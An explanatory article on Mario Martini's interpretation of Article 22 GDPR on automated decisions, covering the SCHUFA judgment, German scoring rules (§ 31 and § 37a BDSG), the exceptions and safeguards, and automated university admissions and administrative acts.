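# Mario Martini on Article 22 GDPR and automated individual decision-making

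## Article 22 and Martini's writings on it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data and has applied in all member states since May 2018. Article 22 deals with decisions that a machine makes about a person, such as when a bank's software refuses a loan and no employee looks at the application. The article forbids such decisions in principle but allows them in three cases, and requires protection for the person concerned in those cases.

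The wording of Article 22 is short and sometimes awkward, and lawyers have argued over most of it. Mario Martini, a German professor of public law, has interpreted it in detail. He wrote the chapter on Article 22 in a standard German commentary on the GDPR and returned to the subject in articles, expert opinions and a book.

### The text of the article

Paragraph 1 sets out the basic rule that the data subject, the person whose data is processed, has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Withdrawing a state benefit has a legal effect, while refusing a loan doesn't change the applicant's legal position but can affect them just as seriously. The paragraph expressly includes profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates or predicts aspects of a person, such as reliability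 or performance at work. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this "right" is a ban that binds companies from the start or something the person has to invoke.

Under paragraph 2, the basic rule does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the data subject and the controller (the company or authority that determines why and how it processes the data), if EU or national law authorises the decision, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. The second exception is an opening clause, which lets member states make their own rules. Germany has done so in its federal data protection act, the Bundesdatenschutzgesetz (BDSG).

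When the controller relies on a contract or on consent, paragraph 3 requires it to take suitable measures to protect the person's rights and interests. These measures must at least allow the person to have a human intervene, to state their point of view and to contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, paragraph 2 requires the statute itself to contain suitable safeguards.

Paragraph 4 limits all three exceptions. The decision may not be based on especially sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place in either case. An insurer therefore cannot let software decide on the basis of medical records just because the decision is necessary for a contract.

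Three other articles and a recital also deal with automated decision-making. Article 13 requires a controller that collects data directly from the person to disclose that it uses automated decision-making, and to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the expected consequences. Article 14 imposes the same duty when the data come from another source. Article 15 lets the person ask for the same information later. The recitals are explanatory passages that precede the articles and guide their interpretation without creating duties. Recital 71 gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision, and it mentions an explanation of the decision, which Article 22 does not.

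This wording dates from 2016. Several initiatives to reform the GDPR were under way at the start of 2026 but had not yet produced final results, according to Datenschutz PRAXIS's *DSGVO-Reformdiskussion voll in Fahrt* (2026).

### From the French act of 1978 to the GDPR

The idea behind Article 22 is much older than the GDPR. *Grundrechtliche Argumentation im Kontext von Artikel 22 DSGVO*, a Duncker & Humblot monograph on the fundamental rights behind the article, traces it to French law. France's data protection act of January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of human behaviour on an automated profile of the person. Authorities and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The word "solely", the subject of much of the later dispute, goes back to that second rule.

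The EU adopted the idea in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required member states to write into their own law a right for every person not to be subject to such decisions. The article covered only processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, and named work performance, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct as examples.

Article 22 kept this structure almost unchanged, as Cotogni (2024) shows by comparing the two texts in *The Explainability of Automated Decision-Making*. The GDPR added explicit consent as an exception and dropped the condition that the data subject must have asked for the contract. Both changes favour controllers. But the GDPR also strengthened the safeguards. The directive gave the data subject little more than the right to put forward a point of view, and the GDPR added human intervention and the right to contest the decision. Cotogni regards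 the safeguards as the key difference between the two provisions. That seems right, since a person who may only comment on a decision has no means of changing it.

### The commentary and its editions

A German legal commentary goes through a statute provision by provision. Each provision gets its own chapter, in which a named author explains the terms one by one, collects the judgments and literature, and takes a position where these conflict. Commentaries are not binding, but courts and lawyers use them because someone with a problem under Article 22 can turn directly to the chapter on it. They matter even more for a new law, because there are hardly any judgments to consult.

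The paragraphs of each chapter carry marginal numbers (*Randnummern*, abbreviated Rn.), which lawyers cite instead of pages. For example, "Martini, in: Paal/Pauly, 2nd ed. 2018, Art. 22 Rn. 17" gives the author, the editors, the edition, the provision and the paragraph. The edition matters because authors revise their chapters, and a passage can move, change or be deleted between editions.

Paal/Pauly is a commentary on the GDPR and the BDSG, edited by Boris Paal and Daniel Pauly and published by C.H. Beck. Paal's *Schriften- und Vortragsverzeichnis* (2026) lists four editions, dated 2016, 2018, 2021 and 2026. Martini certainly wrote the Article 22 chapter in the second and third editions. He cites his chapter in the second in a 2019 expert opinion, and the table of contents of the third lists him as the chapter's author. Paal names only the editors of the fourth edition, so it is unclear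 whether Martini still comments on Article 22 there. This matters because the second and third editions appeared before the EU's Court of Justice gave its first major judgment on the article in December 2023, so Martini's views in them don't take it into account.

The chapter runs to about 34 pages in the third edition. Buchner's *Art. 22 DS-GVO* (2024), the corresponding chapter in a rival commentary from the same publisher, has 17. Martini also wrote on the right to object in Article 21 and on most of the controller's duties in Articles 24 to 35. Paal, partly with a co-author, commented on the information duties in Articles 13 to 15, which also bear on automated decisions, and other contributors covered the BDSG's provisions on scoring and automated decisions. A view cited to "Paal/Pauly" is therefore not necessarily Martini's.

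The commentary is behind a paywall, so this account relies on Martini's freely available texts and on scholars who cite the commentary by marginal number.

### Martini and his other texts

Martini came to data protection from general public law. He wrote his doctoral thesis on environmental law and qualified as a professor in 2006 at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg, with a study of the market as an instrument by which the state steers distribution. After a professorship in Munich he took a chair at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer. From 2016 he also headed the digitalisation programme of the German Research Institute for Public Administration, and in 2018 and 2019 he sat on the federal government's Data Ethics Commission, according to the author's page at Duncker & Humblot. The profile *Univ.-Prof. Dr. jur. Mario Martini* of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich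 gives October 2024 as the start of his present professorship there, in public law and digitization. (A welcome note, the university's *Prof. Mario Martini*, has July.)

Martini sets out his reading of Article 22 in five texts besides the commentary. The first two are articles from 2017. *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* (Martini, 2017), published in the law journal *JuristenZeitung* (JZ), surveys the risks of algorithms and proposes ways to regulate them. The other, written with David Nink for *NVwZ-Extra*, a supplement to a journal of administrative law, discusses fully automated administrative procedures and the protection of personality. The book *Blackbox Algorithmus* followed in 2019. In May of that year he completed an expert opinion for vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. This opinion, *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte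 Entscheidungsprozesse* (Martini, 2019), designs a system of control for algorithmic decisions. *Automatisch erlaubt?* (Martini, Botta and colleagues, 2020) is a legal examination of five uses of algorithmic systems, which he wrote with Jonas Botta, David Nink and Michael Kolain for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation.

These five statements are not independent. The JZ article summarises interim results of a research project funded by the federal justice ministry and announces a monograph on it. The vzbv opinion incorporates the article and *Blackbox Algorithmus* directly into its text. Agreement between the statements shows that Martini kept the same view over these years, but adds no support for that view.

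### People as objects of a program

Martini sees Article 22 as resting on the idea, drawn from fundamental rights, that algorithms must not degrade people to mere objects of a program's decision. He writes that the EU legislature had in mind the line "Computer says no" from the British comedy series *Little Britain* as a picture of the society it wanted to avoid. According to marginal number 8 of the commentary, letting machines decide about people would in principle contradict the legal order's ideas of human dignity and individual autonomy. Hartmann and Kriebel (2021) quote this passage in *Art. 22 DSGVO, Art. 1 GRCh und HAL 9000*, a conference talk on the purpose of the rule.

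In German law, the word "object" recalls the Federal Constitutional Court's microcensus decision of 1969, which held that making a human being a mere object in the state violates human dignity. The idea comes from Kant, who held that rational beings must never treat each other merely as means. It might also apply to profiling software, which, as Martini describes it, makes statements about individuals on the basis of group probabilities and finds correlations where a fair judgment might need causes. For example, someone who lives in the Berlin district of Neukölln gets worse credit terms than an equally solvent person in Charlottenburg, and her own repayment history may not be considered at all.

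But a program may make these decisions better than people do. A model that predicts defaults more accurately than loan officers will turn away fewer applicants who would have repaid. It is not obvious why the law should send those applicants back to a less accurate human, or why dignity should require it. Martini concedes that in many contexts algorithms are superior to human decision-making, with its fluctuations and prejudices, but answers that they are still not free of discrimination and lack an ethical compass.

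His main example is Compas, a program that estimates for American courts whether an offender will commit further crimes. Martini reports that it overstates the risk for black offenders, with a gap between forecast and reality twice as large as for white offenders. The analysis he cites, by the news organisation ProPublica, found something narrower. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black people as high-risk about twice as often as white people. Either way, Compas is a flawed program, so it is a weak answer to an objection about good ones. The argument that programs lack an ethical compass is a better answer where a decision calls for a value judgment, as in sentencing, but it carries less weight for a forecast of whether someone will repay a loan.

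Hartmann and Kriebel go further. They consider the usual complaints that machines are less transparent than people, harder to influence and worse at deciding, and conclude that the quality of decisions can hardly justify a general ban. On influence, they argue that people may want to sway a decision-maker because the decision is wrong, but if errors are the exception, it is unclear why they should support a ban on all automated decisions. People may also want influence because they consider their own case special, but this conflicts with equal treatment, and critics of algorithms usually complain of too little equality. Hartmann and Kriebel add that discrimination is not inherent in automated procedures, which must be compared with human decision-makers, who also discriminate.

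They still keep the ban, but justify it on grounds meant to hold even if the machine were perfect. On their reading of Kant, norms bind because those who set them and those who must obey them are both ends in themselves. A machine is not an end in itself, so it cannot be the author of a norm. Its decision therefore primarily violates a basic conception of law, and may also injure the dignity of the person concerned. This argument escapes the accuracy objection because it does not depend on how well the machine performs.

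It is less certain whether the argument fits Article 22. It suits a tax assessment better than a refused loan, because a private lender that refuses a customer is not setting a norm for anyone. In many systems, people also set the rule themselves. A bank, for example, chooses the minimum score for a loan, and the software applies it. The argument is most plausible for systems that learn their decision rules from data, but Article 22 does not distinguish these from systems that apply a simple cut-off.

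The exceptions are hard to reconcile with any account based on dignity, including Martini's. German constitutional law treats human dignity as inviolable, so no competing interest can outweigh it. Yet paragraph 2 permits solely automated decisions when a contract makes them necessary. The words "in principle" in the commentary allow for this but do not explain it. Paragraph 3 provides a possible answer, because someone who can demand a human being, state her case and contest the result takes part in the procedure and is no longer merely its object. A rival commentary that Hartmann and Kriebel quote similarly describes the purpose as protection against being at the mercy of an opaque technical process without a chance to bring in one's own rights and interests. This rationale holds up reasonably well even when the machine is accurate, since a very good model still gets some people wrong and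 its average accuracy does not help them. But it supports a right to be heard, which is much weaker than a ban.

The choice of rationale also affects how broadly the rule should apply. Hartmann and Kriebel conclude from their rationale that courts should read bans on machine decisions broadly. Martini starts from the idea that people must not be treated as mere objects, but he still reads Article 22 narrowly and excludes software that only supports a human decision.

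## What counts as a solely automated decision

Martini bases his narrow reading of Article 22 on two words in its first paragraph, "solely" and "decision". But he does not think the software must evaluate anyone's personality for the article to apply, and by 2020 he treats it as a ban. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has since confirmed that it is a ban and rejected his narrow reading of "decision".

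### Right or ban

If Article 22 only gives people a right that they must invoke, a bank may let software refuse loans until an applicant objects. If it is a ban, the bank breaks the law with the first refusal unless an exception applies, and a supervisory authority can act without a complaint. The difference matters because an applicant who doesn't know that software turned her down has no reason to object.

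In the 2017 article, Martini writes that the GDPR gives people a defensive right (*Abwehrrecht*) against fully automated procedures. Three years later, Martini and colleagues call the same rule a ban in principle. He need not have changed his mind, because in German constitutional law, defensive rights protect people from state interference whether or not they invoke them. For example, the state needs legal grounds to tap a telephone even if the owner never complains. Martini, a public lawyer, may well have meant the word in this sense, but the article leaves open whether the person has to object first.

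The argument that Article 22 creates a right people must invoke, rather than a prohibition, starts from its wording. On the day the EU legislature adopted the GDPR, it also adopted a directive on data protection in policing that requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions. In Article 22 it wrote "right" instead. The article is also in the chapter on the rights of the data subject, directly after the right to object, and Article 12 obliges controllers to help people exercise their rights under Articles 15 to 22. Recital 71 also uses the words "should have the right" of the data subject.

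The exceptions, however, suggest that Article 22 is a ban rather than a right to object. If controllers could make automated decisions until someone objected, they would have little need for explicit consent. Consent would do little to prevent a later objection, because the GDPR lets people withdraw it at any time. Recital 71 also says that such decisions "should be allowed" in the listed cases, which would be unnecessary if they were already lawful. These arguments seem stronger than the one based on Article 22's placement in a chapter on rights, since a ban can work just as well there.

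The EU's data protection authorities had already read the provision as a general ban in their joint guidelines on automated decisions, revised in February 2018. The CJEU settled the matter in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the credit agency in the case. It held that Article 22(1) lays down a "prohibition in principle" and that the person concerned does not have to invoke a breach of it. The court gave few reasons, referring to the Advocate General's opinion and inferring from paragraph 2 and Recital 71 that solely automated decisions are lawful only in the listed cases. It did not discuss the arguments from placement or from Article 12.

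### How much a person must contribute

The meaning of "solely" determines how easily a controller can escape Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. In 2017 Martini wrote that the article covers only decisions made without any human influence, which would make this very easy.

The vzbv opinion sets a higher threshold for human involvement. Martini writes there that Article 22 covers decisions without substantial human intervention, by which he means that the person contributes something of their own to the decision. He cites marginal number 17 of the second edition of his commentary. Martini and colleagues use both versions in 2020. In their summary they refer to procedures without any human participation, but in a later passage they consider whether an official appreciably influences the decision, again citing the commentary. Martini's considered view is probably that the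 person must contribute something of their own, since the stricter-sounding phrases appear in a survey article and a summary, where authors tend to abbreviate.

Suppose a bank's software recommends approving or refusing each loan application, and a loan officer confirms every recommendation. If any human influence is enough, her click may take the decision outside Article 22. Under the test that requires a contribution of her own, the decision remains solely automated if she clicks without opening the file. She does contribute if she reads the file, considers whether the software has missed something and then agrees, even if she has never departed from a recommendation.

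An authority can't distinguish these two cases by her approval rate alone, because a careful officer with very good software might also agree every time. It would need other evidence, such as how many minutes she spends on a file, whether she sees anything besides the score, and what happens to officers who disagree with the software. It would also have to look at the individual decision, because an officer who overrides the software in some cases does not contribute to the decisions she accepts without checking.

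The data protection authorities' guidelines lead to much the same result. They state that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that routinely adopting the machine's output without influencing the result does not count as involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Martini's test focuses on what the reviewer adds, while the guidelines also cover what the controller has enabled her to do. The guidelines are easier to enforce, since an inspector can check a reviewer's powers and training more easily than her thoughts. But Martini's test would presumably also rule out a reviewer without authority, because an opinion that cannot change the outcome hardly contributes to it.

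The threshold matters more because Martini accepts that controllers may avoid the article by designing their decision process accordingly. Martini and colleagues discuss eAdvisor, a program that Arizona State University uses to guide students through their degrees. If such a program classifies a student as "off track" and automatically blocks her from choosing courses until she has seen an adviser, Article 22 in principle forbids this. If the software only prepares the decision and a human adviser makes it, the article does not apply, and they openly say that universities can avoid its requirements this way. Under the low threshold of 2017, a university would only need to add a button for the adviser to press, while the higher threshold would require advisers who have time to look at the student's record.

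The same study goes further for criminal courts, demanding that software not bind judges even in practice and that its design counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. But these demands follow from judicial independence and other constitutional guarantees, which do not protect a loan applicant when a bank employee reviews the application in a hurry.

### Rules that do not evaluate personality

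Like the 1995 directive, § 6a of the old BDSG covered only the evaluation of personal aspects. It therefore did not cover simple if-then rules, such as admitting every university applicant whose school-leaving grade is above a cut-off. Martini and colleagues argue that the GDPR has dropped this limit, citing the commentator Ulrich Dammann. On their reading, software that applies a grade cut-off takes a solely automated decision, even though it only compares two numbers.

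The wording of Article 22(1) supports the view that a decision can fall under the article without evaluating personal aspects. The provision covers automated processing "including profiling", and profiling is by definition the evaluation of personal aspects. If every decision under the article had to involve such an evaluation, the words "including profiling" would be superfluous.

The opposing, narrower reading can rely on Recital 71, which describes the decision as one "evaluating personal aspects". The CJEU repeats this phrase when it explains what "decision" means, and later describes the processing behind Article 22 as involving the evaluation of personal aspects. These passages give the reading only limited support. Both sides in the SCHUFA case agreed that credit scoring is profiling, so the judges had no reason to consider a rule applied without evaluating anyone. A recital also cannot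 add a condition that the article doesn't contain.

Without the old limit, however, Article 22 could cover a great deal of ordinary software, including a cash machine that refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty. Some of these cases fall outside the article because the effect on the person is too small, and the contract exception will permit many others. These filters make Martini's broad reading workable, but it does not fit well with his idea that the article protects people from becoming objects of a program. With a grade cut-off, for example, teachers have evaluated the applicant, other people have chosen the threshold, and the machine only compares the grade with it.

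### Martini's case against the German scoring rule

Until November 2026, § 31 BDSG regulated scoring in Germany. A company could use a score to decide about a contract only if a scientifically recognised statistical method showed that the data were relevant to the prediction. It could not calculate the score from address data alone, and had to notify the person beforehand if it used any address data. Credit agencies could include only certain unpaid debts in their scores, such as those that a court had confirmed, that the debtor had acknowledged, or that the debtor had not disputed after two written reminders and a warning.

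Although these rules protected borrowers, Martini concluded in a footnote of the 2017 article that § 31 breached EU law because Germany had no power to enact it. His argument starts from the word "decision". He argues that an automated assessment of someone's creditworthiness only prepares a decision, so Article 22 covers it only where it leads directly to an automated decision, with no human decision in between.

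The GDPR is meant to harmonise data protection law throughout the EU, so Germany needed an opening clause to enact § 31. The opening clause in Article 22(2)(b) permits only exceptions to the ban in paragraph 1. If scoring as such does not fall under that ban, Germany cannot use the clause to regulate it.

The remaining possible basis is Article 6(1)(e), which allows processing for a task in the public interest and lets member states specify the details. Martini limits this provision to specific public tasks and excludes private commercial purposes such as assessing credit risk, so neither route gives § 31 a basis. He concedes that scoring matters to the credit industry and that credit keeps the economy running. But he argues that if macroeconomic benefits were enough, companies could claim a public interest for a great deal of processing and easily undermine the GDPR's system.

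Martini's argument is neat, but it proves slightly less than he claims. By his own account, Article 22 applies when a score leads automatically to a refusal. The opening clause is available for these cases, and § 31 also governed the use of scores in them. His reasoning therefore shows that the rule went too far by covering scores that a human then considered, but not that the whole rule was invalid.

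### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that calculates scores and supplies them to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

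OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020 because there was no proof that SCHUFA had breached § 31. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU answered yes, on certain conditions. It noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" and read the word broadly, since Recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure". The result of a creditworthiness calculation can therefore be a decision. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. To assess its effect on the person, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. An agency therefore already takes a solely automated decision when it calculates a score, if the company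 that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract.

The judges' main reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic involved to the applicant. The bank might have to, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The judges therefore rejected the view that the score is merely a preparatory act, which was Martini's starting premise.

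A commentator on Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that it was far from clear whether a score could count as a decision, and that the CJEU resolved the point by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description of the banks' practice. The test therefore depends on facts that SCHUFA does not control. The same score may be a decision if a bank follows it almost blindly, but only decision support if a bank weighs it against other information, so SCHUFA would have to know how each bank uses its scores to know its own duties.

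The judgment also changes the position of the loan officer who approves every recommendation. If the recommendation follows an agency's score, an applicant no longer has to prove that the officer contributed nothing, because the agency has already made the decision. But the reasoning concerns situations with three parties. A bank that calculates its own scores knows how they work and can explain them, so the gap does not arise in the same way. The broad meaning of "decision" might still cover such scores. If it does not, the outcome again depends on the meaning of "solely", which the judgment hardly discusses.

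The CJEU did not reject all of Martini's argument about § 31. The Wiesbaden court had reasoned, much as Martini did in his footnote, that if scoring fell outside Article 22, Germany had no opening clause and probably no power to enact § 31. If scoring fell within Article 22, § 31 could be a legal basis, but the court doubted that it was adequate because it regulated only the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU placed SCHUFA's scoring within Article 22, so it never had to decide whether Martini's conclusion followed from his premise.

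The CJEU nevertheless gave the Wiesbaden court several reasons to doubt § 31. A national law that permits solely automated decisions must provide safeguards that include human intervention and a right to challenge the decision. It must also respect the general principles of the GDPR and the grounds for lawful processing in Article 6. The CJEU named consent, contract and legitimate interests as the grounds likely to matter for SCHUFA, and held that member states may not add rules on these. It did not name public interest, which fits Martini's view that private scoring does not serve a public task. The CJEU left the final assessment of § 31 to the Wiesbaden court, but warned that SCHUFA would automatically be breaching the ban if the provision was incompatible with EU law.

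Martini was wrong about the status of SCHUFA's scores, but he had good reason to distrust § 31. His openly available texts on Article 22 all predate the judgment.

### From § 31 to § 37a

The German government soon proposed replacing § 31 with a new § 37a. Its bill, which the Bundestag printed in 2024, referred expressly to the judgment but did not become law. The second attempt succeeded as part of a law on consumer credit, which the Bundestag passed on 17 April 2026. The Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the federal law gazette, published it on 18 May, and § 37a replaced § 31 on 20 November 2026.

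The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the report of the committee that drafted the final text, describes § 37a as an exception to the ban in Article 22(1). The new provision covers both creating and using scores, so the Wiesbaden court's objection that the old rule regulated only their use no longer applies. It also gives people the right to contest a decision based on a score, to state their view and to have a human decide, none of which § 31 provided.

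The limits on data are much stricter than before. Scores may not use sensitive data such as health data, nor a person's name, age, sex or address, data from social networks, or payments into and out of bank accounts. They may not concern minors. Scores must still be based on a scientifically recognised statistical method, and the rules on unpaid debts remain. The committee expects the new provision to affect only about a dozen companies.

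The digital industry association Bitkom (2024) argued that the first draft of the change exceeded the power that Article 22(2)(b) gives to member states, and saw no reason why the lawfulness of using an address should depend on whether it goes into a score. Bitkom (2026) added that the total ban on address and account data endangers established methods of fraud prevention, and that the rule does not provide the legal certainty it was meant to. In Bavaria, the Free Voters have proposed in a parliamentary motion, *§ 37a Bundesdatenschutzgesetz* (Bayerischer Landtag), that the state government press for an early evaluation.

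Bitkom has an interest in looser rules, but its argument about legislative power deserves to be taken seriously, and Martini's old footnote helps explain why. § 37a applies to every score that someone creates or uses to decide about a contract, whereas the SCHUFA judgment brings a score within Article 22 only if the recipient draws strongly on it. Where a bank gives a score little weight and an employee really decides, Article 22(1) does not apply and the opening clause gives Germany no power to set conditions. Martini's objection to § 31 therefore still applies to this part of § 37a, which succeeded it. § 37a is easier to defend for scores that largely determine the outcome, because Germany can justify the limits on data as safeguards against discrimination, which the CJEU expressly required. It is less certain that such safeguards may include a total ban on address data, because the same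 judgment forbids member states to fix the balance of interests once and for all.

The same law also added a rule to § 30 BDSG that avoids the dispute over "solely", because a loan applicant does not have to show that the loan officer merely clicked to approve an automated result. According to the Bundesgesetzblatt, a consumer who applies for a loan can demand that a person at the lender intervene whenever the credit check involves automated processing of personal data. She can then have the check explained, state her own view and have the lender review its decision.

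## The exceptions and the safeguards they require

A bank that wants software alone to refuse loans must rely on contractual necessity, a law or the applicant's explicit consent. Martini wrote in 2017 that Article 22 permits many departures from its basic rule, and in 2020 Martini and colleagues called the exceptions far-reaching. Each exception has conditions, however, and the strength of the ban depends on them.

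### Necessity for a contract

Martini's 2017 article mentions the contract exception in a footnote and does not discuss when a decision is "necessary", although the scope of the exception depends on that word. For example, an online lender might argue that it can't promise an answer within seconds unless software makes the decision, while a critic would reply that the loan contract requires a credit check but not an automatic one.

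If "necessary" means that no human could take the decision, the exception covers hardly anything, because a person can nearly always do the same work more slowly. If it means that automation is useful to the business, the exception covers almost every company with customers. Under a middle reading, automation would be necessary only if the company could not offer the service at a reasonable cost with human decision-makers. A lender with a few hundred applications a month could probably afford them, but a payment provider that must accept or reject thousands of purchases an hour could not.

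In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would change Article 22, including this exception. The package was still unfinished at the start of 2026.

### Explicit consent

Consent is valid only if people give it voluntarily, know what they are agreeing to and agree to a specific purpose. Martini and colleagues illustrate this with software that advises students. A student normally has to tick a box to consent. Using the program or failing to opt out is not enough.

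The requirement that consent be voluntary is the hardest one for public authorities to meet. A university that keeps students out of a course until they agree to the data processing puts pressure on them, and in cases of doubt the GDPR treats consent given to an authority as involuntary. Martini and colleagues think consent can still be valid if the university makes the program optional and attaches no disadvantage to a refusal. But they consider a statute a more reliable basis, because students can withdraw their consent at any time and the program is fully efficient only if it covers everyone.

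An optional program can work for advice, since a student who declines can see a human adviser. It works much less well for university places, because applicants compete for them. A university would have to rank applicants who accepted the software against those who insisted on a person, and it could hardly promise that the choice made no difference. Given Martini's doubt, an authority could therefore rarely rely on consent when distributing something scarce.

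Martini objects to consent in dealings with companies because people rarely read what they agree to. He argues that they value control over their data but usually choose an immediate benefit over the effort of reading pages of legal text. He therefore wants the law to treat data protection partly as a collective good, with the state checking whether consent forms are fair instead of leaving this to each reader. He thinks Article 7 GDPR, which sets conditions for consent, takes first steps in this direction but does not go far enough. Buchner (2020), in *Mensch versus Maschine*, similarly complains that the GDPR's information duties often overwhelm people with overlong boilerplate in practice.

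Consent under Article 22 must be explicit, which should make it harder to hide an automated decision among other terms. But people can tick an extra box without reading the text beside it. They may then not learn that they can ask for human intervention afterwards, so the safeguards may do little for them.

For sensitive data, a controller may have to rely on consent. A program that records how often a student reports sick for exams processes health data. Martini and colleagues argue that advising students, unlike disaster protection, does not serve a substantial public interest. A university can therefore generally use such data only if the student expressly consents.

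### Human review, a hearing and a challenge

The rights in paragraph 3 to human intervention, a hearing and a challenge depend on each other. If a lender's software refuses an applicant because it has wrongly matched her with a debtor of the same name, the refusal stands unless she can point out the mistake and someone with the power to change the result reads her explanation.

Paragraph 3 covers only contract and consent, and a statute needs only "suitable" safeguards. Martini and colleagues still conclude, reading paragraph 2 together with paragraph 3 and Recital 71, that a legislature cannot provide regular audits and leave out the human reviewer. In their view, a law on automated university admissions must let applicants demand that a human check the result and give them a proper hearing.

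The EU legislature presumably left the statutory exception out of paragraph 3 on purpose, which counts against this reading. But it may have done so because paragraph 3 places duties on controllers, whereas under the statutory exception the legislature that authorises the decision has to provide the safeguards. Recital 71 lists human intervention and the right to challenge a decision without limiting them to the exceptions for contract and consent, and a recital can help to interpret a word as vague as "suitable". The CJEU has since required the same safeguards of national laws in the SCHUFA judgment, so Martini's position on this point has held up.

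A human reviewer can only correct the software's decisions afterwards. Martini and colleagues also make demands on the software itself. Recital 71 calls for suitable mathematical or statistical procedures, and they take this to mean that algorithms must meet scientific standards and use correct data, citing marginal number 39d of the commentary. The demand for correct data has the firmer legal basis, because Article 5 GDPR makes accuracy a binding principle. They support the demand for scientific standards only with the recital, which cannot create a duty by itself. A legislature that wants to guarantee those standards should write them into the statute, as Germany did for credit scoring.

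Even the binding duty is hard to enforce, because a person who sees only her score cannot check the data behind it. Buchner points out that the risk of errors grows with the amount of data a system processes, especially the risk of attributing someone else's entries to her.

### University places by algorithm

The 2020 study applies these rules to university admissions. Since the 2018/2019 academic year, France has distributed places through a program called Parcoursup. Its predecessor took account of where applicants lived. Most of the leading universities are in Paris, so pupils from the wealthy city centre had an advantage over those from the suburbs when applying to them. Only a long court case revealed the full extent of this. Martini and colleagues ask whether Germany could introduce its own central automated system.

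They see good reasons to try. Software is typically free of careless mistakes, favouritism and bribery, whereas wealthy American families had paid more than 25 million dollars in bribes for places at elite universities. Germany also already uses software to reduce the pool of applicants in the first step of its central procedure for subjects such as medicine.

But Article 22(1) forbids software from making the final selection alone, since the decision uses personal data and determines whether someone may study. Consent is doubtful for the reasons above, and a public university does not normally admit students by contract. The legislature therefore has to authorise the procedure expressly and include the right to human review.

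Parliament also has to set the admission criteria. German constitutional law gives applicants a right to a fair share in the available places, and parliament must take the essential decisions about such rights itself. Universities may fill in details but may not invent criteria, and the companies that write the software certainly may not. Parliament's own choice is limited too. The courts have rejected quotas for a state's own residents, and Martini and colleagues argue that an applicant's finances have no factual connection with access to education. Berlin's gender quota failed on the narrower ground that federal law provided no basis for it.

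A learning system could undermine this arrangement by finding its own criteria. It might find that students from certain districts drop out more often and mark down applicants from there, although nobody decided that residence should count. It could do the same with parents' wealth. Martini and colleagues think neither spot checks nor passing some applications to human decision-makers in advance would be enough to prevent this. They don't explain at length why, but the likely reason is that each rejection can look plausible by itself, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants.

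They therefore want the authority to test the whole system regularly with artificial data. For example, a tester could enter pairs of invented applicants who differ only in their address and compare the results. Learning systems may allocate places only once they meet a demanding standard, which is to effectively rule out discrimination and other departures from the statutory criteria. Until then, only software with fixed rules may be used.

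The French example only partly supports this conclusion. As they describe it, residence was simply one of the program's criteria, so the program disadvantaged the suburbs without a learning system. Fixed rules help only if outsiders can find out what they are. The standard is also too strict for human selectors to meet, since nobody can rule out that an applicant's accent influences an interviewer. The better argument for fixed rules is that parliament chooses the criteria, and it can only defend or repeal criteria it knows exist.

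Most of these demands come from German constitutional law. A statute with the necessary safeguards might satisfy Article 22 without a complete list of criteria, and a private employer that uses software to select applicants doesn't need parliament to choose its criteria.

### Fully automated administrative acts

Since January 2017, § 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to fully automate administrative acts, meaning binding official decisions in individual cases, only if a separate legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority no discretion or margin of assessment. Ludwigs and Velling (2023) give online vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee as examples in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*.

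The separate provision ensures that lawmakers, rather than the authority, choose which procedures are suitable. They also have to accept that programmers must adapt the software whenever the law changes, which can take considerable time. An authority's internal guidelines are never enough. A regulation or by-law may be enough, but parliament has to act where the decisions are essential to fundamental rights.

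In their 2017 article, Martini and Nink read the second condition strictly. Some statutes prescribe a normal outcome and let officials depart from it only in unusual cases. Martini and Nink exclude all decisions under such statutes from § 35a, even the normal ones a machine could apparently handle, because someone first has to check whether a case is unusual. Ludwigs and Velling find this convincing but would still allow automation where general reasons, such as binding guidelines, leave only one lawful outcome.

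Martini and Nink also doubt that § 35a satisfies Article 22, and Lewandowski (2024) reports and shares this doubt in *Zautomatyzowana decyzja administracyjna w niemieckim postępowaniu administracyjnym*. The section gives people no right to contest an automated decision or to have an official reassess it. A companion rule in § 24 requires the authority to consider relevant facts that a person submits and the automated procedure would miss. But on Lewandowski's reading, the authority may still omit a prior hearing and a statement of reasons. The gap is most serious where the law does not let a person ask the authority to review its own decision through an administrative objection, because the person then has to go to court.

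Martini (2017), in *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch „Moderner Staat“*, took the same position before the Bundestag that June. He wrote that a fully automated administrative procedure is incompatible with Article 22 if the people subject to it cannot demand a human official and state their view.

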